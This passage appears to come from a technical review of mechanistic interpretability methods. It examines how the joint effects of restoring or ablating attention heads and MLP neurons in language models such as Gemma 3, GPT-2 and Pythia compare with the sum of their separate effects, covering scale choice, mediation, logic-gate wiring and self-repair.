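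Percentages are safer if the denominator is the same in all four runs, as in the normalised shift of Yoon and colleagues. For a single pair, dividing by the distance between the negated and the plain question rescales the interaction without changing its sign. But pairs with small distances can dominate the average, since an interaction of −0.2 on a distance of 0.5 counts as −40%, while an interaction of −1 on a distance of 10 counts as −10%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports effects as a share of the difference between an intact and a corrupted run. In one comparison, it excludes facts to which the intact model gives a probability below 0.1, because the ratio becomes unstable when that difference is small.

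Dividing the interaction by the summed single effects carries the same risk. If the single effects are small or have opposite signs, their sum can be close to zero and the percentage can be huge. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated heads and selected MLP neurons, alone and jointly, in medical language models. For AlphaMed-8B, the interaction was −1.806, or −23.7% of the sum. The paper calls this ratio unstable and relies on the undivided value.

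### A ceiling on the original answer

In Gemma 3-12B, 2.55 of the shortfall's 2.81 nats appear in the log-probability of the original answer. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, and this ceiling is an obvious possible cause. The two single restorations raised the log-probability by amounts that add up to 7.49 nats. If the original answer started above −7.49 on the negated question (a probability of about 0.06%), it could not have risen by the full sum. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same saturation, in which an answer's log-probability stops rising much once it is the model's top guess, even if its logit continues to rise.

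For single-token answers, this ceiling cannot explain a shortfall in the gap. Write z for an answer's logit and L for the softmax's normalising term, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits. Then

log-probability of the original answer = z(original) − L

log-probability of the alternative = z(alternative) − L

In any one run, both answers have the same L, so it cancels from the gap and from the gap's interaction term. If the logits add exactly but L does not, both log-probabilities have the same interaction term. In the two-answer example, each log-probability is 1.17 lower than the value obtained by adding the effects of the single changes, so the gap remains additive.

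The negation data do not follow this pattern. If the ceiling alone had caused the original answer's shortfall of 2.55 nats, the alternative should have fallen by 7.36 nats, which is 2.55 more than the sum of its single drops (4.80). It fell by 4.55, slightly less than that sum. If all answers were single tokens, the difference between the two logits would be sub-additive too, by 2.81 nats.

The shortfall's split between the two answers does not show which logit caused it. The original answer's logit may have risen by less than the sum of the separate effects. The figures would be the same if that logit rose by exactly the sum, the ceiling on log-probability reduced the rise in the answer's log-probability by 2.55 nats, and the alternative's logit fell by 2.81 nats less than the sum. Distinguishing these cases requires the logits themselves, measured against a fixed reference such as the average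 logit over the vocabulary, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output.

### Answers of several tokens

The cancellation fails for answers longer than one token, whose log-probability is a sum over tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. The first tokens of both answers follow the same prompt, so they share a normalising term. The second tokens follow different text, such as "Mad" in one answer and "Par" in the other, so the model computes different logits for them and the normalising terms no longer cancel. Each later token then adds its own ceiling effect to the gap, because its log-probability cannot exceed zero.

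Suppose that the second token of the original answer has a probability of 50%, and that each restoration alone adds 2 to its log-odds. Its log-probability rises by 0.57 after each single restoration but by only 0.67 after both, because it cannot rise by more than 0.69. The joint rise is therefore 0.46 nats less than the sum of the two single rises, although the log-odds add exactly. Several such tokens could account for a noticeable part of the 2.81 nats.

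The design of the experiment limits this effect. Yoon and colleagues intervene only at the last prompt token, so the intervention can influence later tokens only through attention to that position and through what the model computes from it. Once the model has written "Mad", "rid" may be nearly certain in all four runs and so contribute almost nothing. The contribution probably varies with the type of answer, and may be larger for people's names than for colours.

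Scoring only the first token avoids the problem, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names that span several tokens. Yoon and colleagues also score the first token in a separate test of two heads, where restoring the heads lowered the alternative's first-token logit lead by 0.378 and 0.125. This measure cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token, such as the names of two people who share a first name. For the additivity test, it would help to report the interaction separately for the first token and the remaining tokens, or to repeat the calculation on pairs where both answers are single tokens.

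### Counting matching answers

Yoon and colleagues also report how often the model gives its original answer after each restoration. In Gemma 3-12B, the match rate is 4.6% without intervention, 37.4% with the heads restored, 43.6% with the neurons restored and 56.3% with both. If the separate gains of 32.8 and 39.0 points were additive, restoring both would give a match rate of 76.4%, which is 20.1 points above the observed rate.

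If restoring the heads brings back the model's original answer to a question, restoring the neurons too cannot bring it back a second time. Pharmacologists face the same problem with two drugs that each kill a share of cells, and often use a rule called Bliss independence, which multiplies the survival rates. If one drug leaves 60% of cells alive and the other leaves 50%, independent drugs together should leave 60% × 50% = 30% alive.

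For the match rates, the questions that do not return play the part of the surviving cells. Restoring the heads leaves 62.6% of them unmatched, restoring the neurons leaves 56.4%, and 95.4% are unmatched to begin with. The rule predicts

unmatched after both = 62.6% × 56.4% / 95.4% = 37.0%

and so a match rate of 63.0%. The joint rate is 6.7 points lower. The multiplicative rule therefore accounts for two thirds of the additive shortfall in Gemma 3-12B and about 60% of it in Gemma 3-4B. The table gives these predictions, and those of a third rule that adds changes in log-odds. All are calculations from the published rates.

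| Rule for independent effects | Gemma 3-12B, predicted | Shortfall in points | Gemma 3-4B, predicted | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add | 76.4% | 20.1 | 80.4% | 20.8 |
| Unmatched shares multiply | 63.0% | 6.7 | 67.9% | 8.3 |
| Changes in log-odds add | 90.5% | 34.2 | 83.2% | 23.6 |
| Observed | 56.3% | | 59.6% | |

The remaining 6.7 points are uncertain. Yoon and colleagues give 95% intervals of 32.8% to 43.0% for the heads, 39.0% to 48.5% for the neurons and 50.7% to 62.0% for both. The half-widths of these intervals sum to about 12 points when each single rate is weighted by its influence on the multiplicative prediction, even without the baseline's uncertainty. As with the shifts, this sum is only an upper limit. Going by the published figures alone, Gemma 3-12B's match rates are compatible with the multiplicative rule.

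The model always picks its most probable next token, so each question either matches or does not. Multiplying the unmatched shares assumes that the joint restoration succeeds exactly when at least one single restoration does, and that success with the heads is independent of success with the neurons. These assumptions may not hold. Questions with a small gap are probably easy to restore either way, which would make the successes overlap. If the successes were independent, 18.0% of the questions should match under both single restorations. An overlap of 24.7% would fully explain the joint rate. The outcomes for individual questions would show whether the overlap is that large.

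A threshold can also make the combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. If a question starts with a gap of −4 and each restoration adds 3, neither restoration alone recovers the original answer, but the two together do. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against discrete measures in exploratory work because such measures attribute the whole effect to whichever change crosses the threshold.

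The log-odds rule follows from a different idea of independence, in which each restoration adds the same amount to every question's gap and these amounts add exactly. If the starting gaps also follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), and the model returns to the original answer whenever the gap becomes positive, then changes in the log-odds of the match rate add. For Gemma 3-12B, this rule predicts a match rate of 90.5%, which increases the shortfall to 34.2 points. The multiplicative rule predicts a lower rate because it assumes that a question which neither restoration changes alone will not change under both. A researcher who thinks that independent components add in the gap therefore cannot use the multiplicative rule to explain the shortfall away.

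### Failure cases

Yoon and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of negation on questions where the model had wrongly repeated its original answer despite the negation. They removed what five heads contributed from tokens such as "Spain", doubled the changes that negation causes in the 256 selected neurons, or did both. The five heads were those whose attention to such tokens fell most under negation, so this set differs from the one in the restoration experiment.

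Every question in this group matched at the start, so a lower match rate now means a larger effect. The multiplicative rule predicts the combined match rate by multiplying the match rates from the two single interventions. The predictions below are again calculated from the published table.

| Model | Heads only | Neurons only | Both, if drops add | Both, if rates multiply | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
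| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 60.0% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 53.5% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 51.7% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

If the drops are expected to add, all four models fall short, by 2.6 to 6.7 points. Under the multiplicative rule, three models fall short by 2.0 to 2.9 points, and the effect in Qwen3.5-9B is 0.7 points larger than predicted. With 473 to 606 pairs per model, 2 points correspond to about ten pairs. The published intervals for the joint effect, measured against random controls, extend more than 4 points to each side. These data therefore give little reason to reject the multiplicative rule.

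They also provide a weak test of it. In Gemma 3-12B, the heads alone lower the match rate by 5.1 points, so the additive shortfall could be no larger than 5.1 points even if the heads had no effect once the neurons had changed. The shortfall is 4.1 points, so most of the heads' small effect disappears. The heads have their largest effect in Gemma 3-4B, where they lower the match rate by 15.8 points alone and by 9.1 points after the neurons have changed.

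Log-odds don't help here because a match rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so any finite prediction would depend on how far below 100% the experimenter clips the starting rate. The continuous gap would avoid this problem and would also capture questions on which the model moved towards a new answer without reaching it.

### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Statisticians have long distinguished interactions that depend on the scale from those that do not. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulated example with 1,000 observations, in which y is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is significant in a regression on y but not in a regression on log(y), where its estimated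 coefficient is −0.018 (p = 0.57).

With real data, it can be hard to know which scale is right. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which the risk of lung cancer, relative to people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos alone and 43.1 for both. Multiplying the relative risks predicts 221.3, far more than observed. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9, which is less than observed, but not significantly. They note that biological knowledge rarely favours one scale, and that the choice may depend on the purpose. The additive scale matters for public health because it measures how many more people are affected. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds.

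The mechanism is better known for transformers, and it is a reason to measure the difference in logits between two single-token answers. Separate direct contributions to that difference add as long as the final normalisation stays constant. A match rate may still be the better choice for estimating how many failures an intervention would fix.

In a single four-run test, if both single effects are positive and the joint effect is larger than either, some increasing transformation will always remove the interaction by making the single effects add up to the joint one. For the single shifts of 21.4% and 24.7% and the joint shift of 35.2% in Gemma 3-12B, raising each to the power 1.64 is enough. Nothing about the model gives a reason to choose this power, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against scales that are hard to interpret. A proposed scale should also work on data not used to choose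 it. In Gemma 3-4B, the same power predicts a joint shift of 39.6%. The observed shift is 36.5%, although its interval includes the prediction.

Another way to reduce the dependence on scale is to compare doses, as pharmacologists do. The experimenter would find how many of the top neurons have the same effect as the five heads. If that number were 200, the experimenter could compare restoring the five heads plus 256 neurons with restoring the top 456 neurons. Any increasing transformation of the output leaves the order of these two results unchanged. The test would show whether adding the heads has more effect than adding further neurons, which is a narrower question than whether the heads and neurons act independently.

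No increasing transformation can remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of a type of hormone-replacement therapy associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). The failure cases contain a possible reversal in Llama 3.1-8B. Removing only the heads' contributions lowers the match rate by 2.8 points, but removing them once the neurons' changes have doubled raises it by 0.3 points. That increase amounts to one or two pairs and could easily be chance.

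The evidence of a reversal is much stronger in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion test of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating the 118 heads outside the known set of 26 lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.07 when the 26 were already ablated. If individual prompts show the same reversal as the average, no increasing transformation of the logit difference can make the effects of ablating the two groups additive.

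## What a shortfall says about shared pathways

Two interventions can achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects whether or not they work partly through the same pathway. In the negation study, a shared pathway would mean that restoring the heads already moves the neurons some way towards their restored values, so restoring the neurons as well repeats part of the change. The results of Yoon and colleagues fit this account, but they also fit a network in which the selected neurons take no input from the selected heads.

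### From shortfall to pathway

The inference depends on three premises. The shortfall must be larger than the variation between questions. Separate effects must add on the output measure. The response of everything downstream of the two sets to their combined change must equal the sum of its responses to the separate changes. If all three hold, one set must feed the other. Earlier sections covered the first two premises, but the four runs don't test the third.

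If the neurons read the heads' outputs, the separate effects of intervening on the heads and on the neurons both include the change that the heads cause in the neurons. Adding the two effects counts that change twice, but it occurs only once in the joint run.

Suppose the neurons' activations don't depend on the heads' outputs, and both sets write directly to the final residual stream. If the answers are single tokens and the final normalisation stays constant, the two sets' effects on the log-probability gap add exactly.

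In a third network, the neurons still don't depend on the heads, but a later neuron outside both sets takes the sum of the two sets' outputs as input. If the later neuron's output levels off above a certain input, either restoration alone may bring it to its maximum, and the joint effect then falls short of the sum of the separate effects. If the later neuron responds only above a threshold, the two restorations may activate it together but not separately, and the joint effect then exceeds that sum.

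A shortfall can mean that one set acts through the other, or that both sets affect the same later unit. Either could be called a "shared pathway", but an experimenter can distinguish them by holding the selected neurons fixed while intervening on the heads. This removes part of the heads' effect if they act through those neurons, but none of it if the two sets only converge later.

Additive effects do not prove that the routes are separate, either. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a head affects the answer only through a neuron that needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". When the corrupted prompt is made of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron alone brings back the full answer. Restoring both has the same effect as restoring the neuron alone, so the effects add perfectly even though the head's effect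 depends entirely on the neuron.

### The linear case

A network without any nonlinearity can also produce a shortfall. Let h be the heads' output and n the neurons' activation, each treated as a single number, and let

y = a h + b n

n = c h + u

Here y is the output measure and u is all other input to the neurons. The coefficient a covers every route from the heads to the output that avoids the selected neurons, including routes through other neurons.

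Write Δ for the value on the plain question minus the value on the negated one, so that Δn = cΔh + Δu. The three restorations change y as follows:

- heads alone, with the neurons recomputed: aΔh + bcΔh
- neurons alone: bΔn = bcΔh + bΔu
- both: aΔh + bΔn = aΔh + bcΔh + bΔu

The term bcΔh occurs in both single effects but only once in the joint effect, so

shortfall = bcΔh

The mediated effect is the part of the heads' effect that reaches the output by changing the neurons. In the invented example about Madrid and Paris, the mediated effect and the shortfall were both 2.

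If the neurons counteract the heads, bcΔh has the opposite sign to the rest of the heads' effect. The joint effect is then larger than the sum of the separate effects, because fixing the neurons prevents them from offsetting the change in the heads.

The selected heads and neurons can affect each other when their layers interleave. In Gemma 3-12B, the five selected heads are in layers 25, 27, 31 and 34, with two in layer 31, and the neurons can come from any layer after 24. A neuron in layer 30 could affect a head in layer 34, which could then affect a neuron in layer 40. Since Yoon and colleagues replace values only at the last token, the earlier neuron would act mainly by changing which tokens the later head attends to.

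Let δn be the change in the neurons when the experimenter restores only the heads, and δh the change in the heads when the experimenter restores only the neurons. The linear shortfall is then

shortfall = b δn + a δh

which is the heads' effect mediated by the neurons plus the neurons' effect mediated by the heads. The two terms can have opposite signs and cancel.

This kind of double counting can happen whenever an experimenter measures one route at two points. Yoon and colleagues also traced how negation travels between tokens in Gemma 3-12B by swapping parts of the attention output between the paired prompts. Swapping the part that passes from the negation word to words such as "the capital of" shifted the preference by up to 15.1%, peaking in layers 8 to 11. Swapping the part that passes from those words to the last token shifted it by up to 21.9%, in layers 22 to 25. Swapping the direct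 path from the negation word to the last token shifted it by at most 1.3%. If the two larger effects belong to successive stages of one route, adding them would count the same influence twice. Yoon and colleagues caution that the separate measurements do not identify a unique sequence, because the paths can interact downstream.

### Fixing values and adding vectors

The linear shortfall depends on how the experimenter intervenes. Restoration fixes a component at a chosen value and so overrides anything that earlier components would have changed in it. The alternative is to add a set amount to whatever the component computes. In the linear network, adding p to the heads' output and q to the neurons' activation gives

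- heads alone: ap + bcp
- neurons alone: bq
- both: ap + bcp + bq

The joint effect of the head and neuron interventions is exactly the sum of their separate effects, even though the connections between them are the same, because the neurons still respond to the heads when both interventions are applied.

This suggests a test that needs few extra runs. For each question, the experimenter records how each component's values differ between the plain and negated versions, then adds these differences on the negated question instead of fixing the values. The experimenter does this for the heads alone, the neurons alone, and both together. If mediation alone caused the shortfall in Gemma 3-12B, adding both sets of differences should shift the preference by about 46.1%, the sum of the single effects, rather than 35.2%. If later units or the output measure caused it, much of the shortfall should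 remain.

Adding differences imitates the plain question less closely than restoration does. The neurons receive the heads' influence twice, once through the network and again as part of the added difference, so they can overshoot their plain values. Unusually large activations may also make later layers respond differently. A remaining shortfall would therefore be weaker evidence against mediation than its disappearance would be for it.

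### A possible split in Gemma 3-12B

If the linear model holds and influence runs only from the heads to the neurons, the published averages determine each part of the joint effect:

| Part of the joint effect | Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the heads only | aΔh | 35.2 − 24.7 | 10.5 |
| From the heads through the neurons | bcΔh | 21.4 + 24.7 − 35.2 | 10.9 |
| Through the neurons only | bΔu | 35.2 − 21.4 | 13.8 |

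Under this hypothesis, about half of the heads' effect passes through the 256 selected neurons, and about 44% of the neurons' effect originates in the five heads. The rest of the neurons' effect comes from other inputs that also change under negation, such as unselected heads or the signal already present at layer 24.

Influence "through the heads only" avoids the selected neurons, but some of the 10.5 points may still pass through the other 353,024 neurons in the later layers. If so, selecting more neurons would move points from the heads-only part to the shared part.

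The split is calculated from averages, and the four runs would give the same three numbers if the heads had no effect on the neurons and both fed into a saturating unit. The 10.9 points would then measure that unit's curvature.

### Holding one set still

A direct test restores the heads while holding the selected neurons at their values from the unmodified negated run. A second run restores the neurons and holds the heads instead. Each run measures the effect of the restored set when it cannot act through the other.

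The two wirings that gave identical four-run results in the invented example now give different results. The table also includes a network with separate routes for comparison.

| Wiring | Heads restored, neurons recomputed | Heads restored, neurons held | Neurons restored, heads recomputed or held | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons read the heads | +4 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Both sets feed a later unit | +4 | +4 | +3 | +5 |
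| Separate routes | +4 | +4 | +3 | +7 |

The extra runs also split any shortfall into three terms:

shortfall = (heads' effect lost by holding the neurons) + (neurons' effect lost by holding the heads) + (sum of the two held effects − joint effect)

This identity does not assume linearity. The first two terms measure influence that passes from one set to the other. The third is the interaction that remains when neither set can affect the other, so it comes from nonlinearity in the output measure and in everything downstream.

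In Gemma 3-12B, if all of the shortfall comes from heads feeding neurons, holding the neurons should reduce the heads' shift from 21.4% to 10.5%, while holding the heads should leave the neurons' shift at 24.7%. If it all comes from neurons feeding heads, the heads' shift should stay at 21.4% and the neurons' should drop to 13.8%. If influence runs in both directions, both shifts could drop, but the remaining shifts should still sum to 35.2%. If neither drops, the sets do not act through each other. The published intervals extend about 3 points on either side of each average, so the 1,540 validation pairs should be enough to distinguish a loss of 10.9 points from no loss.

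Holding the neurons fixed while restoring the heads may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, because the neurons cannot respond to the restored heads. As a control, the experimenter could hold 256 random neurons from the same layers. If that removed a similar share of the heads' effect, the reduction would have little to do with the neurons selected for negation.

Yoon and colleagues held both sets at their negated values in their follow-up on the negation signal. The same method could be used to study how the sets influence each other, by holding one set while restoring the other.

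Path patching is more selective because it changes only the input that one component receives from another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two structures. In the first, one component acts through a second. In the other, it acts directly, and the second component amplifies or partly cancels its signal. Patching whole components one at a time gives the same result for both structures. In the linear model, the first structure has a = 0, so the heads add nothing once the neurons have their restored values. In Gemma 3-12B, the heads still add 10.5 points after the neurons, so the selected neurons probably do not carry the heads' whole effect.

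### Direct and indirect effects of a changed prompt

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied tests of this kind to GPT-2. It took its definitions from medical statistics, where a drug may act on a disease directly or by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. The paper's equivalent of the drug was a change of word. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" raised the probability of "he" from 3.1% to 31.5% and lowered that of "she" from 22.4% to 2.4%.

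Vig and colleagues measured the direct effect of changing a word in the prompt by making the change while holding a component, the mediator, at its original value. They measured the indirect effect by keeping the original word but giving the mediator the value it takes after the change. In a linear network, the two effects sum exactly to the total effect. They found that this was approximately true for the attention heads of GPT-2, but noted that nothing guarantees it in a nonlinear model. With their measure, the effects sum to the total when changing the mediator has the same effect under both prompts.

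A linear network therefore passes this test, because the direct effect excludes anything that passes through the mediator and so nothing is counted twice. It can still fail the additivity test for heads and neurons, because the single effect of restoring heads includes what passes through the neurons. An experimenter could apply the same definitions to the negation study with another run that leaves the heads alone and sets the neurons to the values they take when only the heads change. If the neurons mediate the 10.9 points, this run should shift the preference by about 10.9%.

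Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of joint interventions with the sum of the separate indirect effects. For attention heads, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, and they concluded that the heads work mostly independently. For what they call neurons, the joint effect was far larger than the sum (112.3 against 4.0 in GPT-2 small), and they concluded that neurons compound one another's effects.

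These "neurons" are entries of the vectors that represent a word at each layer, not hidden units of an MLP, which makes the result more surprising. If the network and the measure were both linear, the separate effects of the first-layer entries would already sum to the total effect, because replacing all of them is the same as replacing the word. Later layers would count much of the same influence again, so the sum across all layers should exceed the joint effect.

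The output measure probably explains much of the reversal. Vig and colleagues used the relative change in a ratio of probabilities, which makes independent effects look super-additive. On a single prompt, separate effects that sum to 4.0 can multiply to a joint effect of up to e⁴ − 1, or about 54. Averaging over prompts can widen the gap further. The attention experiments used other prompts, on which changing a word had a total effect of only 0.12 to 1.05, so the ratio could create much less apparent interaction. The difference between heads and neurons is therefore partly due to effect size.

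### AND and OR

When two sets converge on a later unit, logic gates describe the extreme cases. An AND unit is active only if both inputs are present, and an OR unit if at least one is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built an OR gate from a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added two more types. If two heads each write 1 or 0 and x is their sum, the gates are:

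- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x)

All three gates have the same wiring and differ only in how the later unit responds. In the table, an experimenter either ablates A and B when both are present or restores them when both are missing. The ADDER's output is halved so that every gate has a maximum of 1. The last row is a chain in which B copies A's signal to the output and recomputes unless the experimenter holds B fixed.

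| Wiring | Drops from ablating A, B, both | Ablation | Gains from restoring A, B, both | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | sub-additive | 0, 0, 1 | super-additive |
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | super-additive | 1, 1, 1 | sub-additive |
| ADDER | ½, ½, 1 | additive | ½, ½, 1 | additive |
| A feeds B | 1, 1, 1 | sub-additive | 1, 1, 1 | sub-additive |

For the gates, the shortfall changes sign between ablation and restoration because the two methods compare the same four states but start from opposite ends. If I is the interaction term for restoration, the shortfall is −I for the gains from restoration and +I for the drops from ablation. The shortfall for a chain keeps its sign because fixing B overrides A's influence on B in either direction. In the linear case, it is bcΔh for both methods.

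The negation experiment could therefore be repeated in the opposite direction, by running the plain question and inserting the heads' and neurons' values from the negated one. If the joint effect again fell short of the sum, that would suggest that one set feeds the other. If it exceeded the sum, that would suggest that both sets feed a later unit or that the output measure is curved, since either would turn a shortfall into an excess when the direction is reversed. If one set feeds the other and one of these other causes is also present, either result is possible, so this test complements holding one set still but does not replace it.

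The reversal also affects which components researchers find. Ablating one input of an OR changes nothing, because the other still works. Restoring one input of an AND also changes nothing, because the other is still missing. Chen and colleagues therefore classify connections that matter only under ablation as AND, those that matter only under restoration as OR, and those that matter under both as ADDER. *CLUE* (2025), on making models forget selected knowledge, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on how circuits change in further training, use the same scheme.

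Chen and colleagues tested the classes in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections of the same class and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

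The AND result is the most informative, because the classification did not guarantee it. An OR connection has a small effect on its own almost by definition. The ADDER result is consistent with independent contributions, but the KL divergence cannot show that they add exactly. The classes also depend on the search's cutoff for keeping a connection. If the search keeps more connections under ablation than under restoration, it mislabels some ADDER connections as AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the same number under both.

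In the reported examples, AND gates mostly combine different functions, and OR gates mostly combine copies of the same one. In an AND example, one type of head needs a signal from heads that detect a repeated word and another from heads that look one word back. In an OR example, heads that steer the model away from the repeated name receive similar signals from several apparently interchangeable heads. The evidence for this pattern comes from one task and one search method.

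The gates in this scheme concern only connections into one receiver. Cutting the connection from A to the receiver leaves A's influence on B intact, so a chain from A to B cannot cause a shortfall in this scheme. Yoon and colleagues instead replace whole component outputs, so both chains and gates can contribute to a shortfall. Their selection rule may also favour OR-like neurons, because it relies on a gradient from the unmodified negated run. In Chen and colleagues' small model, a gradient method applied to the damaged run missed both inputs of an AND gate, because neither has an effect alone.

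### Two readings of the negation result

Restoring heads and neurons together on a negated question had a sub-additive effect. If the damage is the loss of the original answer, "Madrid", this looks like a logical OR, where returning either the heads or the neurons to their values from the question without the negation brings the answer back.

But the plain values also disrupt negation. With respect to the new answer, each restoration ablates something that "not" had changed, and a sub-additive ablation looks like an AND. The model prefers "Paris" only if the heads and the neurons are both in their negated state. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B".

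"Redundancy" is therefore an ambiguous description of the shortfall. The heads and neurons are partly redundant for recovering "Madrid", because either can do some of the same work, but producing "Paris" comes closer to requiring both, so a failure in either set weakens the result. An engineer who took "redundant" to mean that negation would still work after the loss of one set would be wrong.

For the original answer, the result lies about halfway between an ADDER and an OR gate. With a pure OR, restoring the neurons alone would achieve as much as restoring both, but it achieves 70% as much. If the single effects were equal, a pure OR would make the joint effect fall 50% short of their sum, whereas in Gemma 3-12B it falls 24% short.

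The components' roles fit the AND reading somewhat better, because AND gates in GPT-2 small usually combined components with different functions. Yoon and colleagues found that some heads retrieve less of the original answer under negation and others support the answer category, while the neurons promote particular alternatives. However, a chain in which the neurons respond to weaker retrieval would produce the same shortfall without any gate.

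### Factual recall as a sum

Recalling a fact without negation is a contrasting case. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. They found heads that read the subject and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", and heads that read the relation and promote countries in general. Other heads do both, and the MLP layers promote many answers of the right type. The model answers "Italy" because all of these components promote it.

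They call a computation additive if several components each directly support the correct answer, with different patterns of support, and their sum favours that answer even when some of them alone would not. Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score of "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5, so the total is positive only for multiples of 6.

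The example also shows how one network can be both an ADDER and an AND. For the number 6, the total is 0.5. Deleting either circuit lowers it to −0.5, and deleting both lowers it to −1.5, so the effects on the score add exactly. But either deletion alone changes the answer to "false", and deleting both cannot change it further, so the effects on accuracy are sub-additive.

Chughtai and colleagues measured contributions to the correct answer's logit across the dataset, leaving out several components that suppress the answer. Subject heads provided 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. The researchers also removed each mechanism's direct contribution in turn, rather than using an ordinary ablation, which other components can offset. The loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less likely, increased for all eight relations they report, by 11% to 714%.

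This evidence concerns only direct effects. Chughtai and colleagues did not remove two mechanisms together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects, so the percentages do not show that total effects are additive.

Other experiments in the study come closer to testing whether the sources are separate. Some subject heads promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country, so their output depends little on the relation. For prompts about sports, swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes did not reduce performance on average, so those heads seem to carry little information about the athlete. For prompts about countries, the same swap slightly reduced the logit difference.

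The separation is less clear in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation words to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Information about the subject had evidently reached the relation words before the head read them, so the subject and the relation words were not independent sources.

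It is also unclear whether the MLPs depend on the relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers may read the outputs of these heads, or may read the relation directly. Suppose that 10 of the MLPs' 30 percentage points came from reading relation heads. Ablating the relation heads would then remove 34 points, ablating the MLPs 30, and ablating both 54, if nothing else changed. The joint effect would be 10 points short of the 64-point sum, even though the direct contributions add exactly. Ablating the relation heads while holding the MLP outputs at their original values would reveal the shared pathway, because the drop would shrink from 34 points to 24.

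## When other components compensate for an ablation

When an experimenter ablates a set of heads, downstream components receive different inputs and change their outputs. These changes often offset part of what was removed, so the measured effect is smaller than what the heads contributed. They can also make it misleading to add the separate effects of ablating heads and ablating neurons, because the remaining components may respond differently when both are missing.

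### Repair and the interaction term

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the same idea to account for the whole loss:

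drop in the output = contribution removed − repair

Repair is the sum of the changes in all other components' direct contributions, plus the effect of the final normalisation. It is negative if the ablation makes the rest of the network support the answer less.

Under zero ablation, the contribution removed is whatever the components added in the intact run, so the contributions of two sets add exactly. It follows that any interaction must come from repair:

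I = repair after ablating both − repair after ablating the heads − repair after ablating the neurons

When only the heads are ablated, the neurons may provide some of the compensation, which they cannot do when both are ablated together. In the table, which uses invented numbers, two sets that do not affect each other each add 3 to the output, and a third component outside both sets responds when they are ablated.

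| Response of the third component | Ablate the first set | Ablate the second set | Ablate both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| Restores 40% of any loss | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Restores any loss up to 2 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Restores 2, but only if both are missing | −3 | −3 | −4 | +2 |

The effects of ablating two sets of components can still add when another component compensates. If that component restores a fixed share of any loss, both sets look less important than they are, but their effects add. If it can restore only a limited amount, that amount is subtracted from each single effect but only once from the joint effect, so the joint effect is larger than the sum (super-additive). If it responds only to large losses, so that the joint ablation triggers it but the single ablations don't, the joint effect is smaller than the sum (sub-additive).

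### Backup heads

The first well-documented case comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang et al. (2022) studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. Three heads, which Wang et al. call name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output. They ablated these heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names.

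Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the answer, and selected eight that had taken over the role. In the intact model, four of these backup heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John". The team suggested that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work when parts fail.

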